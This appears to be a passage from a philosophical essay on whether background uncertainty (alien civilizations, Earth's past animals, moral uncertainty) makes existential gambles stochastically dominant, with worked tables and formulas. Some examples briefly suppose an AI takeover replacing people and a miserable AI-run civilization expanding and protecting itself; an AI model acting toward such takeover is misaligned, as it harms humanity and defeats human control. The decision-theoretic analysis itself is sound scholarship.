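A few other civilizations can be enough to require a gamble. The required multiple is 1.87 with one other civilization and 1.24 with ten unrelated ones. The government that could either secure a future worth 0.4V or take an even chance of one worth V would have to gamble if there were only four other civilizations. Tarsney's stricter condition, which covers any two options, requires an option's expected advantage to exceed its expected disadvantage by about 15% with 100 unrelated civilizations and by 1.4% with 10,000.

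To see whether N is likely to be this large, we can divide the universe into regions the size of the affectable region. The smallest finite universe contains between 50 and 2,700 of them, depending on which limit we use. If each region has one civilization with roughly humanity's prospects, an existential choice is close to small even in the smallest universe. If only one region in a hundred has such a civilization, the smallest universe contains at most 27, and the choice is small only if the universe is much larger than this minimum. A crowded universe would help the argument because it would have more civilizations and each would have less room, which reduces V.

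We should also count only civilizations that last. Suppose 10,000 civilizations arise, but each has only a 1% chance of a long future worth V and is otherwise worth almost nothing. If their fates are unrelated, the standard deviation of their total value is about 10V, the same as for 100 civilizations that each have a standard deviation of V. So a lower estimate of the chance of long-term survival narrows the background as well as reducing the expected value of humanity's future.

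A separate and serious problem is that other civilizations may not exist. Tarsney and Thomas point out that if civilizations arise independently in many places, at least 99% of them should be out of reach. But they call the hypothesis that other civilizations exist "entirely speculative".

If other civilizations exist, we know very little about how good they are. Tarsney and Thomas suppose that the average biosphere produces 10^23 wild animals over its lifetime, and that one biosphere in a million gives rise to an interstellar civilization with 10^35 members. Members of civilizations would then outnumber wild animals by a million to one. The average welfare of those members could be very high, very low or anything in between. Because this uncertainty is about an average they all share, it supports the faster rate of growth, where the spread grows in proportion to N.

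### When other civilizations resemble our own

Whatever makes other civilizations good or bad may do the same to ours, in which case the theorems' independence assumption would fail. For example, competition may always fill technological civilizations with suffering, or most minds in advanced civilizations may run on computers and not be conscious. In either case, we should expect less from humanity's future too.

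Suppose there is a 70% chance that advanced civilizations, including humanity, turn out well, in which case each is worth V on average, and a 30% chance that they turn out badly, in which case each is worth −V. A project that raises the chance of human survival by one in a million has an expected gain of 0.4V × 10^−6. With 10,000 other civilizations, the standard deviation of the background is over 9,000V, so the stake looks tiny in comparison.

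The project still doesn't dominate doing nothing. If civilizations turn out badly, the total is near −10,000V, and saving humanity adds one more bad civilization. This makes the total less likely to reach a given level in that range. Someone who cares most about how bad the worst worlds are can refuse the project, and adding more civilizations won't change that.

So when N is large, we have to ask whether humanity's survival would still be good in expectation if we learned that other civilizations had turned out badly. If it would, and the project also beats its alternatives in expectation under every other hypothesis about the average, a wide enough background can still make the project dominant. If it wouldn't, a cautious person may refuse however wide the background is. Someone could expect survival to be good even then if they think human values are unusually good, or that AI developers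 on Earth can avoid mistakes that others make, but they should hesitate if they expect the same pressures to shape every civilization.

The number of galaxies is a safer source of uncertainty, because it is almost independent of whether humanity will survive or flourish. But uncertainty about it can spread out the very bad totals only if other civilizations may be bad on average, so it doesn't remove the difficulty.

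### Why a sum of many civilizations has thin tails

Even if the civilizations are unrelated to each other and to ours, the distribution of their total value may not have large enough tails. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities of limited size approximately follows a bell curve, which has small tails.

On a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the density at distance d from the centre changes as steeply as on a Laplace distribution with spread σ²/d. If σ is 100V, that spread is 100V at one standard deviation below the centre, 10V at ten and V at a hundred. The background is therefore wide enough for all the totals we might realistically expect and too narrow only at extreme ones. The table compares a long shot with a small sure gain.

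| Long shot's expected gain ÷ sure gain | The long shot is less likely to reach totals this far below the centre | Chance that the background is that low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2 standard deviations | 2% |
| 1.1 | 19 standard deviations | about 10^−83 |
| 2 | 159 standard deviations | about 10^−5,500 |

Strictly, the long shot doesn't dominate the sure gain in any of these cases. But if its expected gain is even 10% larger, a person can prefer the sure gain only by giving enormous weight to totals that have practically no chance of occurring. Dominance permits this, but not many people would want to do it. When the expected gain is only 1% larger, the relevant totals are quite possible, and the person has a real choice.

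Uncertainty about N can restore heavy tails. Suppose the civilizations' values are unrelated and centred on zero, so that for any known N their total roughly follows a bell curve with variance N × V². Suppose also that N follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10,000. Averaging the bell curves over N gives a Laplace distribution with ρ equal to V × √(10,000/2), or about 71V. The table of civilizations assumed this background for 10,000 unrelated civilizations. The astronomer's prior makes N even more uncertain, which makes the tails heavier still.

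A small credence in a wider background helps a lot here. Suppose a person is 99.9% sure that the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100V, and gives the remaining 0.1% to one with a standard deviation of 10,000V. Moving out from the centre, the second curve accounts for most of the probability before the first becomes steep enough to matter. For any total within a few hundred standard deviations of the first curve's centre, the long shot never needs an expected gain more than about 2% larger than the sure gain. Tarsney's argument from doubt about the right distribution works well here because the first curve is already wide in the middle and only its tails fall off too fast.

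### What life on Earth provides by itself

Someone sceptical about aliens is still uncertain about the background, because she doesn't know how much welfare there has been in Earth's past. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. They assume 100 billion mammals alive at any time for 66 million years, with a tenth dying each year, though they believe the true death rate is much higher. The same calculation for all vertebrates, with ten trillion alive at any time over 500 million years, gives 5 × 10^20.

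To get the width of the background from these numbers of animals, we need the spread of our uncertainty about their total welfare. We don't know whether the life of a typical mouse is good or bad overall, and this uncertainty applies to all mice at once, so the spread should be roughly proportional to the number of animals. If we were uncertain only about how each mammal's life happened to go, the spread would be about the square root of their number, or 800 million mammal lives. If we weight mammals by brain size and lifespan, which makes all past mammals equivalent to 10^13 people, the background spread could be around 10^13 lives. It could be as large as 5 × 10^20 only if every vertebrate counted as much as a human.

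| Stake in lives | Stake ÷ spread, if the spread is 10^13 | Stake ÷ spread, if the spread is 5 × 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 (everyone alive today) | 0.001 | 2 × 10^−11 |
| 10^17 (ten billion people on Earth for a billion years) | 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| 10^32 (biological people among the stars) | 10^19 | 2 × 10^11 |
| 10^52 (simulated people among the stars) | 10^39 | 2 × 10^31 |

The background from Earth's past is wide enough to make a choice about everyone now alive a small gamble, but not nearly wide enough to do the same for a choice about an interstellar future. If humanity would never leave Earth, whether the gamble is small depends on how much an animal's life counts compared with a person's, which is a moral question that astronomers can't answer by observation.

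Uncertainty about Earth's past can still settle some choices whose stakes are not small. With a spread of 10^13 lives, a long shot at a vast future dominates saving 1,000 lives for certain if its chance of success is above about one in ten billion. The philanthropist's one-in-a-million project has 10,000 times that chance, so she may have to choose it even if humanity is alone. Independence is also less likely to fail for past animals than for alien civilizations, since whether ancient mice suffered is weak evidence about how humanity's future will go. But this background is far too narrow to settle whether the government should gamble on a larger interstellar future or accept a smaller one.

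Some people may want to leave out the past and the distant universe. Bostrom has discussed a *causal domain restriction*, under which a person evaluates only the part of the world that her actions could affect. This would remove almost all the background. Tarsney and Thomas object that it gives up the idea that we have reason to make the world as a whole better. They also expect about 10^12 mammals to live over the next century regardless of most everyday choices, so those choices would still have some background. But a catastrophe that ended humanity might change those animals' lives too, so they may not provide a background for existential choices.

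Tarsney and Thomas's objection is weaker against someone who simply adds up value. For her, the restriction changes only how much risk she may take, and she might accept that.

### Views on which value levels off

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) reaches a related conclusion by a different route. Part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series on improving the long-term future, it examines whether a wide range of futures would be nearly as good as the best one. One reason to think so is that value might have an upper limit, in which case a modest civilization could achieve most of the possible value.

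*No Easy Eutopia* argues that people who think the value of the whole universe has an upper limit should, in practice, value humanity's resources almost in proportion to their amount, as people who see no upper limit do. The universe is probably so large that it contains a vast number of alien civilizations, so humanity can change its total value by only a tiny proportion. Over such a small change, even a curve that levels off is almost straight.

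This argument applies the reasoning about bending ranges to a stake that looks small beside a universe full of aliens. A stake is small in the relevant sense only if the utility curve bends little across it, and a large total doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a person's utility approaches its maximum exponentially, so that each additional 0.1V of value closes 63% of the remaining gap, and she knows for certain that the rest of the universe is worth 1,000V. A guaranteed future worth 0.4V would close 98% of the remaining gap, while a 50% chance of a future worth V would close only about half of it on average. She therefore prefers the guaranteed 0.4V, just as she would if the rest of the universe were empty.

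The result is different if the remaining gap halves each time total value doubles. When the rest of the universe is worth 1,000V, humanity's future lies on an almost straight part of the curve, so she prefers the gamble. Both functions have an upper limit, but Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion holds only for functions that bend less and less as the total grows. The dominance argument doesn't require this assumption, but it does require the value of the rest of the universe to be uncertain as well as large.

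A case in the essay shows how demanding dominance can be. One option guarantees a "common-sense utopia", a wonderful future that never spreads beyond our solar system. The other has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across the affectable universe and otherwise leads to extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the case to explain why views without an upper limit on value can seem fanatical, since on those views the gamble is far better than the utopia.

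With a Laplace background, the gamble dominates once the background spread is more than about 100,000 times the value of the utopia. A galaxy has over 100 billion stars, so a single civilization that might have filled another galaxy with either happiness or misery could provide enough uncertainty. An upper limit on the value of the whole universe would not justify refusing the gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that someone could instead limit the value of the *difference* humanity makes, which would let her choose the utopia. But they consider it a major problem that such views can favour a stochastically dominated option.

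## What the chance that we are alone does to the argument

Every background so far that was wide enough to make an interstellar choice small depended on other civilizations, which may not exist. Averaging over the possibilities can hide this. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that one star in a trillion produces a civilization and that one star in 10^32 does. If the observable universe has 10^22 stars, she expects it to contain about five billion civilizations on average, but she also thinks there is a 50% chance that it contains only ours. The standard deviation across both possibilities would be enormous, even though humanity's future may be nearly all the value there is if we are alone.

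### A spike in the background

Suppose humanity has a secure future worth V, and someone proposes building an AI system with an even chance of tripling that value and an even chance of destroying it. This is the Basic Gamble on a larger scale, with a gain of 2V or a loss of V. Let q be the credence that humanity is alone, in which case we know the background value almost exactly. If humanity is not alone, the background value follows a Laplace distribution centred on the same value, with a spread ρ much larger than V.

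Let x be the total value of the world if humanity is alone and plays safe. Compared with playing safe, gambling changes the chance of reaching x as follows:

- if humanity is alone, the chance falls by 0.5, because playing safe is certain to reach x and gambling reaches it half the time
- if humanity has company, the chance rises by about 0.5 × (2V − V) ÷ (2ρ), because the density near the centre of a Laplace distribution is about 1/(2ρ).

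Weighting these by q and 1 − q, we find that gambling makes x less likely overall, and so fails to dominate, when

q/(1 − q) > V/(2ρ).

If V is a thousandth of ρ, the right side is 0.0005, so a credence of about 0.05% in being alone is enough to stop the gamble from dominating. Without that credence, an even gamble with the same possible loss would dominate once its gain exceeded the loss by about 0.1%.

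A wider background makes the argument more fragile, because a wider distribution puts less probability on any stretch of length V and so does less to offset a spike at one point. Here, a spike is harmless only if its probability is below about V/(2ρ), though Tarsney notes that a local spike doesn't always weaken the dominance requirement much. If ρ is a billion times V, a credence of one in two billion that we are alone is enough to undermine the argument.

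A larger prize can make up for the spike if q is small enough. With V still a thousandth of ρ, the prize must be about 21 times the loss when q is 1%, and nearly 2,000 times the loss when q is 30%. Once q is above a third, no prize is large enough. The gamble gives up the certainty of reaching x if humanity is alone, and winning can't then make up for that, because if humanity is not alone, winning can lift the total to x only when the background is below its central value, which happens half the time.

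The same reasoning applies to the government choosing between a future worth 0.4V and an even chance of one worth V. The gamble raises expected value by only 0.1V, but if humanity is alone, it lowers the chance of at least a modest future by 0.5. The gamble stops dominating when q/(1 − q) exceeds about 0.1V/ρ. If V is a thousandth of ρ, that threshold is a credence of about 0.01%.

### Who can refuse the gamble

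With a pure Laplace background, the last people to accept a favourable gamble are those who care most about extremely bad totals. The spike doesn't matter at those totals, where the gamble still does better than playing safe. The gamble does worse only near the value of an otherwise empty universe. With the spike, then, the people who can refuse are those whose utility rises steeply between a universe with nothing good in it and one with a single flourishing civilization. Someone might naturally care a great deal that there is at least one good civilization somewhere, and much less whether there are 1,000 or 1,001.

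In the extreme case, a person cares only whether the total reaches x and is 99% sure that humanity is not alone. That possibility adds about 0.025 percentage points to the gamble's chance of reaching x, while the 1% chance that humanity is alone subtracts 0.5 points. The less likely case matters 20 times as much because her choice then determines nearly all of the total.

Most people's utility wouldn't jump at a single point. Suppose a person's utility rises at a constant rate, except between the value of an empty universe and that of a universe with one civilization worth V, where it rises faster. Assuming V is a thousandth of ρ, the table shows how much faster it has to rise there before she refuses the gamble.

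| Credence that humanity is alone | How many times faster her utility must rise |
|---|---|
| 1% | 106 |
| 2.4% | 44 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 38% | 3.6 |
| 85% | 2.2 |

A 0.05% credence that we are alone technically blocks dominance, but at 1% only people with a very unusual utility function would refuse the gamble. At 38%, people with fairly ordinary caution would refuse it too.

Other cautious people would still gamble. If a person's bending range is much longer than V, she is nearly risk-neutral about the choice whether or not humanity is alone. If her utility bends sharply only at a total of −100V, the spike is too far from that total to affect her choice. The spike also has fairly little effect in Buchak's risk-weighted theory, because the theory weights outcomes by their rank rather than by how close the total is to a particular level. With the squared weighting used earlier, a person refuses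 the gamble only if she is more than about 82% confident that humanity is alone.

The chance that we are alone doesn't change the philanthropist's choice either. If one option dominates another under each of two backgrounds, it also dominates under any mixture of them, because its chance of reaching each total is an average of its chances under the two. Uncertainty about past animals is enough to make her extinction project dominate saving 1,000 lives, so she should choose it whether or not humanity is alone, provided the background meets the other conditions. The possibility that we are alone matters mainly for choices between vast futures.

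### How likely it is that we are alone

The *Fermi paradox* is the conflict between the expectation that so many stars would have produced other civilizations and the lack of any sign of them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this expectation comes from putting a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation. They replaced each guess with a probability distribution. Estimates from the published literature gave a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, and distributions meant to reflect current scientific uncertainty gave 38%. After they took account of our failure to detect anyone, the second figure rose to between 39% and 85%, depending on how they modelled the search.

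Most of the uncertainty is about how often life arises from non-living matter. Sandberg and colleagues give this rate a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so they take seriously both a universe full of life and one where life is almost impossible.

Their figures cover only civilizations that are detectable now, whereas the background includes all past, present and future civilizations beyond our influence. Including the rest makes less difference than one might expect. They assume that civilizations remain detectable for between 100 and ten billion years, typically about a million, so counting every civilization over ten billion years would multiply the expected number by only about 10,000. Civilizations that die out quickly also add little to the background.

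Recent work suggests that our not having detected a signal is weak evidence that we are alone. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) models the chance that we would have received a signal since the start of the space age. Even if habitable planets are common, the median chance across a wide range of assumptions is below 42%. It is below 6% if life usually takes about 4.5 billion years to reach the space age, as it did on Earth. With a 6% chance of having detected others by now if they exist, detecting none should raise a 38% credence that we are alone to only 39.5%. With a 42% chance, that credence should rise to 51%.

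Silence may also be weak evidence about whether civilizations run by machines exist. Astronomers have searched for galaxies where a civilization has turned most of the starlight into waste heat and found no clear cases. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that this is evidence against the existence of civilizations that use most of a galaxy's energy, but not of machines that spread without changing how galaxies look.

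### The case for company

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue that humanity is not alone. They start from a standard model in which evolution must pass several "hard steps", each of which usually takes far longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing all the steps grows as a power of the time available, with an exponent plausibly between 3 and 12. Small stars last far longer than the sun, so if their planets are habitable, most advanced life should appear much later than today, and we are among the first 1%.

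Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that some civilizations expand quickly and fill the universe. Newcomers can then arise only while there is still empty space, so all of them are early. They fit this model to our date of arrival and the lack of visible aliens, and estimate that expanding civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

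If they are right, existential choices are small gambles, at least when the other conditions hold. At the density of galaxies they use, the affectable region contains about 38 billion galaxies, and between 1,300 and 380,000 civilizations would share them. The smallest finite universe would have at least 60,000 civilizations, so even if their values were unrelated, humanity's stake would be less than 1% of the background spread. An empty Milky Way fits these estimates well, since there would be at most one such civilization per 100,000 galaxies.

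But the model assumes that expanding civilizations exist and estimates how common they are. The evidence for it is that we appeared early in the universe's history, which has other possible explanations. If no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years and there are six hard steps, we are among the first 11% or so to appear, which isn't very surprising. Hanson and colleagues reply that such a strict limit assumes that advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's.

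If our date is between ten and a hundred times more likely when humanity has company than when it is alone, a 38% chance of being alone falls to between 6% and 0.6%. Only people with steeply bending utility functions would then be free to refuse the gamble. But the drop is not enough to restore dominance when ρ is a thousand times V.

### Alone in the observable universe, or alone altogether

The 38% estimate is for the observable universe, and the whole universe is larger. More stars mean more chances for life, but they lower the chance that we are alone only a little, because the uncertainty about how often life arises covers so many orders of magnitude. The observable universe has nearly 10^11 times as many stars as our galaxy, yet Sandberg and colleagues calculate a 38% chance that we are alone in it, compared with 52% for the galaxy.

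If we treat their uncertainty as a bell curve 50 orders of magnitude wide, a universe 1,000 times larger than the part we can observe lowers the chance that we are alone from 38% to about 36%, and one 10^30 times larger lowers it to about 18%. These extrapolations depend heavily on the width of the curve. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) repeated the calculation and found that the chance fell faster, from 48% for the galaxy to 26% for the observable universe. At that rate, a universe 10^30 times larger would lower it to 1% or 2%.

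In a larger universe, a smaller credence that we are alone is also enough to block dominance. If civilizations share an unknown average value, a universe with 1,000 times as many of them has 1,000 times the spread, so a credence only a thousandth as large would block it. But the chance that we are alone falls by perhaps two percentage points, so a larger universe increases the average spread without making the dominance argument any safer.

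### What our own existence tells us

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that we can't infer from life on Earth how common life is elsewhere. We could only find ourselves on a planet where life had begun, whether that is easy or nearly impossible. In papers from 2023 and 2025, Daniel Whitmire replied that we should ask how likely the evidence was before it came about. For example, 20 heads in a row support the theory that a coin has two heads, even though the tosses are in the past.

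Baak and Snoek apply this reply to the number of civilizations. If n is the expected number in the observable universe, including ours, the chance that at least one exists is 1 − e^(−n). They rule out values of n below 0.051, for which this chance is less than 5%. Doing so lowers the share of possibilities with n below 1 from 26% to 2.4%. They acknowledge that philosophers and statisticians dispute using our own existence as evidence in this way.

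Even 2.4% is almost 50 times the credence needed to block dominance when V is a thousandth of ρ. And even when the expected number is 1, the chance of at least one other civilization is only 42% by the paper's formula.

We could use the same evidence more smoothly by weighting each possible rate of life by its chance of producing at least one civilization. On the bell curve that gives 38%, this reduces the chance that we are alone in the observable universe to about 0.5%. Making the universe 10^30 times larger only reduces it to about 0.3%. Our existence is strong evidence against rates so low that we would expect no civilizations anywhere. But it doesn't favour a rate that produces a million civilizations over one that produces five, since both make it almost certain that at least one exists.

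Our existence could also be evidence that there are many actual histories, rather than that life is common. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) points out that if life is rare enough, a history that contains life should contain exactly one origin of it. Our apparent solitude would then be unsurprising, but the existence of any life at all would be surprising. Both facts make sense if there are many actual histories and most are lifeless. Whether this widens the background depends on whether the total a person cares about includes the inhabitants of other histories.

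Under the stronger *self-indication assumption*, our existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they contain. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) sets out a version that counts only observers who share our information. If one hypothesis implies 10,000 civilizations at our stage that see an empty sky, and another implies only ours, this version multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by 10,000.

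This assumption is just about enough to restore dominance. If we start with a 38% chance of being alone and a 62% chance that there are N civilizations like ours, it divides the odds of being alone by N, from 0.61 to 0.61/N. If the N civilizations share an unknown average value, the AI gamble dominates only when those odds are below about 0.71/N. It therefore dominates narrowly here, but wouldn't if we had started with an 85% chance of being alone. If the civilizations' values are unrelated, the spread of their total value grows only with the square root of N, and the gamble dominates easily from either starting chance.

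But many people who study this kind of reasoning reject the assumption. Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds the arguments for it either flawed or inconclusive, and notes that it is hard to decide who counts as an observer. The assumption also makes a universe with a trillion times as many observers like us a trillion times more credible before we consider any astronomical evidence. Someone who starts with a 38% chance that we are alone, is only 50% confident in the assumption, and averages the results with and without it still ends up at 19%, which is far too high for dominance.

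The assumption also makes humanity's prospects look worse. As Hanson and colleagues note, it favours hypotheses in which many civilizations reach our stage for each one that expands. If most civilizations like ours never spread beyond their own star, we probably won't either.

### Animals and moral uncertainty

The value of a universe without other civilizations might still be uncertain. The table shows how much this uncertainty helps with the AI gamble, assuming a spread of 1,000V if other civilizations exist.

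| Background spread if humanity is alone | Credence in being alone that blocks dominance |
|---|---|
| 0.1V or less | 0.05% |
| V | 0.3% |
| 2V | 9% |
| 2.08V or more | None |

Uncertainty about the value of an empty universe does little to answer the objection until its spread is about as large as the value at stake. If the spread is slightly more than twice that value, the objection disappears completely.

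Earth's past animals are far too few to provide that much uncertainty when the stake is an interstellar future. Animals on other planets could help more, because life might be common even if technological civilizations are not. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that a biosphere contains 10^23 wild animals, so a billion biospheres would contain 10^32. There would be a billion if only one star in ten trillion in the observable universe had one. If each animal counted as much as a person, and we didn't know whether their lives were good on average, our uncertainty about their total value could be as wide as the stake. Matching a future of 10^52 simulated lives would take 10^29 biospheres, more than the number of stars in the observable universe.

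However, estimates of the chance that we are alone come mainly from doubt about whether life begins at all. If humanity is alone because life almost never begins, there are no alien animals either. The reply is stronger if the rare step is the one from animals to technology.

Moral uncertainty could also make the background larger. A person may be unsure whether insects matter, for example. If ten quintillion insects are alive at any time, each lives for a year, and this has continued for 400 million years, about 4 × 10^27 insects have lived. Even if each counted as much as a person, the total would be only 1/25,000 of a future of 10^32 lives. For the background to be large compared with that future, she would need to take seriously a theory that finds value in something far more plentiful, such as a faint form of experience in ordinary matter.

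A modest credence in such a theory doesn't solve the problem. If she gives it half her credence, the chance of a narrow background falls from 38% to 19%. To reduce that chance to 0.05%, she would have to be about 99.9% confident in theories that make an empty universe's value highly uncertain. She would also need a way to compare value between those theories and her others.

Doubts about moral theory often violate the independence condition too. For example, if minds running on computers can't have good lives, then an AI takeover that replaces people with software destroys everything of value on Earth, and alien software adds no value to the background, even if it fills the universe.

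## Stakes and backgrounds with no upper limit

The largest stake considered so far is about 10^58 lives, a limit that assumes the laws of physics are roughly as we now understand them. Because V ignores probabilities, someone who gives even a tiny credence to physics in which a civilization could keep growing forever faces a stake with no upper limit.

She can't use the sufficient condition for dominance. It depends on the largest ratio between the background's densities at two points no further apart than V. Every probability density gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere, so if the points can be any distance apart, the ratio is infinite, and no option that might do worse than its rival can meet the condition. Tarsney avoids this problem by defining an option as a finite list of possible payoffs.

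An option can still dominate without meeting the condition. With a Laplace background, the exponential test works even if gains have no limit. In the *St. Petersburg game*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The game saves two lives if the first heads comes on the first toss, four if it comes on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds one life to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, so an expected-value maximizer would give up any finite number of lives to play. Tarsney notes that background uncertainty sets a minimum number of lives that a person must be willing to give up to play. By the exponential test, the game dominates saving up to about 10 lives for certain if ρ is 1,000 lives, and up to about 40 if ρ is a trillion.

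Unlimited losses are a much bigger problem. A loss of v enters the test as e^(v/ρ), which eventually outgrows any power of v. If the chance of losing more than t lives falls only as a power of t, the average in the test is infinite, and the option can't dominate no matter how unlikely the losses are.

### A future with no expected value

Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined, even if the future's actual value is certain to be finite. This would be a serious problem for anyone who believes that a life matters equally whenever and wherever it is lived, that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in each life, and that the best option is the one with the highest expected value. They could never say that one real option is better than another, or even that two identical options are equally good.

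He starts with the *Pasadena game*, which also involves tossing a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the payoff is 2^n/n, counted as a gain if n is odd and a loss if n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum of the terms approaches about 0.69 when they are added in this order, but it can approach any number if they are reordered. Nothing about the game makes one order correct.

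The Cauchy distribution has the same problem. Its positive half contributes infinity to the average and its negative half contributes minus infinity, so the average is undefined even though the distribution is symmetric about zero. If we cut off a standard Cauchy distribution at −n and n, the average is 0 for every n, but if we cut it off at −n and 2n, the average approaches 0.22 as n grows.

If a person has any chance of facing a gamble like this, their whole prospect has no expected value. Wilkinson accepts that we may be entitled to assign zero probability to anyone ever playing the Pasadena game. His main argument relies instead on a model of the distant future, in which life exists in clusters that the expansion of space has separated, so that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and he assumes that founding is at least as likely as dying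 out. Total value is the sum of the years that each cluster exists, multiplied by the average value of such a year, which may be positive or negative.

He simplifies the result to what he calls the *Aquila game*, in which the probability density of a value v falls as |v|^(−3/2) in both directions. The chance of a gain or loss larger than t then falls only as t^(−1/2), which is too slow for an expected value to exist. It still doesn't exist if good futures are more likely than bad ones, because the gains contribute an infinite positive amount and the losses an infinite negative amount.

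According to Wilkinson's formula for the clusters, however, the tails match the Aquila game only if clusters are exactly as likely to die out as to found new ones. If they die out faster, the expected value is finite. If they multiply faster, they may never die out, which makes the total infinite, and he wants to set infinite totals aside.

But uncertainty about the rates brings the problem back. When clusters die out faster than they multiply, the expected number of cluster-years is one divided by the gap between the two rates. Suppose the gap could be anything down to zero, with all sizes about equally likely. Each range of gaps ten times narrower than the last is then about a tenth as likely but gives ten times as many cluster-years, so each range adds about the same amount and the expected total has no limit. The chance of a total above t falls roughly as 1/t, which is faster than in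 the Aquila game but still too slow to make the expected total finite.

Some readers will object that endless growth is physically impossible, or that some disasters could strike every cluster at once. Wilkinson replies that we don't know either of these things, and that any credence in the model is enough.

### Wilkinson's repair

One response is to give extreme outcomes less weight, by being risk-averse about enormous gains and risk-seeking about enormous losses. Wilkinson prefers to keep risk neutrality and extend expected value theory. Under his *Invariant Value Theory*, we order an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, remove equally probable slices from the two ends and average what remains. The option's value is the number this average approaches as the slices shrink towards nothing, which is zero for the Aquila game.

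To compare two options, we subtract one from the other at each position in the line, median from median and so on, and then remove the ends. Saving a life without changing humanity's prospects then counts as an improvement. Reducing extinction risk is an improvement if a good future is more likely than a bad one, makes no difference if they are equally likely, and makes things worse if a bad future is more likely.

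The repair violates the principle that if one option is better than another, it remains better when we mix both with the same third option. Removing equal slices may also seem arbitrary, since unequal slices could give a different answer. Wilkinson replies that a risk-neutral person should value every symmetric gamble at its midpoint, and that only equal slices give this result.

We can't use the near-expected-value result to determine which of two options dominates if neither option's *simple payoff* has an expected value. The background doesn't need an expected value, and the Cauchy backgrounds in earlier examples didn't have one.

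Someone might have to choose between a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 51% chance of saving ten. If neither option noticeably affects humanity's long-term prospects, the unlimited future is part of her background. The total then has no expected value, so expected value theory alone can't rank the options. The near-expected-value result can rank them, because the simple payoffs are finite and her uncertainty about everything else is very wide.

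In existential choices, humanity's future is part of the payoff. If that future resembles the Aquila game, raising the chance of survival makes both extremely good and extremely bad totals more likely. Neither the philanthropist's extinction project nor her health programme then dominates the other, however wide the background is, so a cautious person could refuse the extinction project without choosing a dominated option. Invariant Value Theory, however, ranks the project above saving any finite number of lives today, provided the future is even slightly more likely to be good than bad. Wilkinson expects any faithful extension of expected value theory to do the same, so a risk-neutral person would have to prefer the project whatever finite good they gave up for it.

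### When losses have a heavier tail than the background can cover

Unlimited losses can prevent dominance even when every option has an expected value. Suppose the background's density at a distance t below its centre falls as t^(−(a+1)), so that the chance of a background worse than −t falls as t^(−a). Compare the status quo with an option that has a positive expected value of m and some risk of huge losses, where the chance of losing more than t falls as t^(−b). For an extremely large t, the option changes the chance of a total worse than −t in two ways:

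- the average gain shifts the total up by m, which lowers the chance by about m times the background density, an amount that falls as t^(−(a+1))
- a huge loss can drag an otherwise ordinary universe below −t, which raises the chance by an amount that falls as t^(−b).

Far enough out, whichever effect falls more slowly is larger. The difference in expected value therefore settles the far left tail only if

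b > a + 1.

If b equals a + 1, the answer depends on the exact sizes of the two effects.

Large losses are rarer than equally bad backgrounds whenever b is greater than a, but that isn't enough. The gain m is fixed, so it changes the chance of a total by a smaller and smaller proportion as the totals get worse.

Under the astronomer's prior, the chance that the universe is more than k times its minimum size falls as k^(−2/3). If distant civilizations share an unknown average value, a is 2/3 and b must exceed 5/3. If their values are unrelated and centred on zero, the total grows more slowly with the size of the universe, so a is 4/3 and b must exceed 7/3. An option's expected loss is finite when b is above 1, so if b is between 1 and the relevant threshold, the expected value exists but doesn't settle the choice.

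For an AI-run future, b depends on how growth compares with the risk of collapse. Suppose a miserable AI-run civilization grows at a rate g per year and has a constant chance r per year of ending. After T years it has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and its chance of lasting that long is e^(−rT). The chance that the total harm exceeds t therefore falls as t^(−r/g), so b is r/g. If the civilization grows by 1% a year, its annual risk of ending must be above about 1.67% for b to exceed 5/3. A civilization that can grow forever and is good at protecting itself would not meet that requirement.

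Let H be the value of a good human future. Suppose a government could deploy an AI system that brings a certain benefit of 0.1H and a one-in-a-million chance of a bad AI-run future. The loss from the bad future is at least H, and the chance that it exceeds tH is t^(−b). There is a 50% chance that the rest of the universe is bad on balance. If it is, the chance that its value is below −tH is (1,000/t)^(2/3) for any t above 1,000.

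| b | Deployment makes totals more likely if they are worse than | Chance that the background is that bad |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no such totals in the far tail | – |
| 1.5 | −10^39 H | 4 × 10^−25 |
| 1.1 | −3 × 10^11 H | one in a million |
| 0.5, as in the Aquila game | −400,000 H | 0.9% |

When b is 1.5, deployment fails to dominate only because of totals that have practically no chance of occurring, and few people would want to refuse for that reason. When b is 0.5, the relevant totals are quite possible, so someone who cares mainly about avoiding the worst universes has a real reason to refuse.

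The same arithmetic favours projects that *reduce* the chance of a bad AI-run future. If b is below a + 1, such a project lowers the chance of extremely bad totals by more than saving any fixed number of lives could. The project must also do at least as well as saving those lives at less extreme totals, where the thresholds for long shots with finite prizes are a better guide.

### Whether physics limits the stake

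Tarsney thinks that, speculative physics aside, the limits on a civilization's size and duration are fairly hard. If he is right, the stake is finite because the affectable region is finite, while the background may still have a heavy tail. Because there is then no chance of losing more than the maximum stake, the difference in expected value always determines which option does better in the far left tail. But this doesn't show that existential choices are small, because the stake could still be large compared with the middle of the background distribution.

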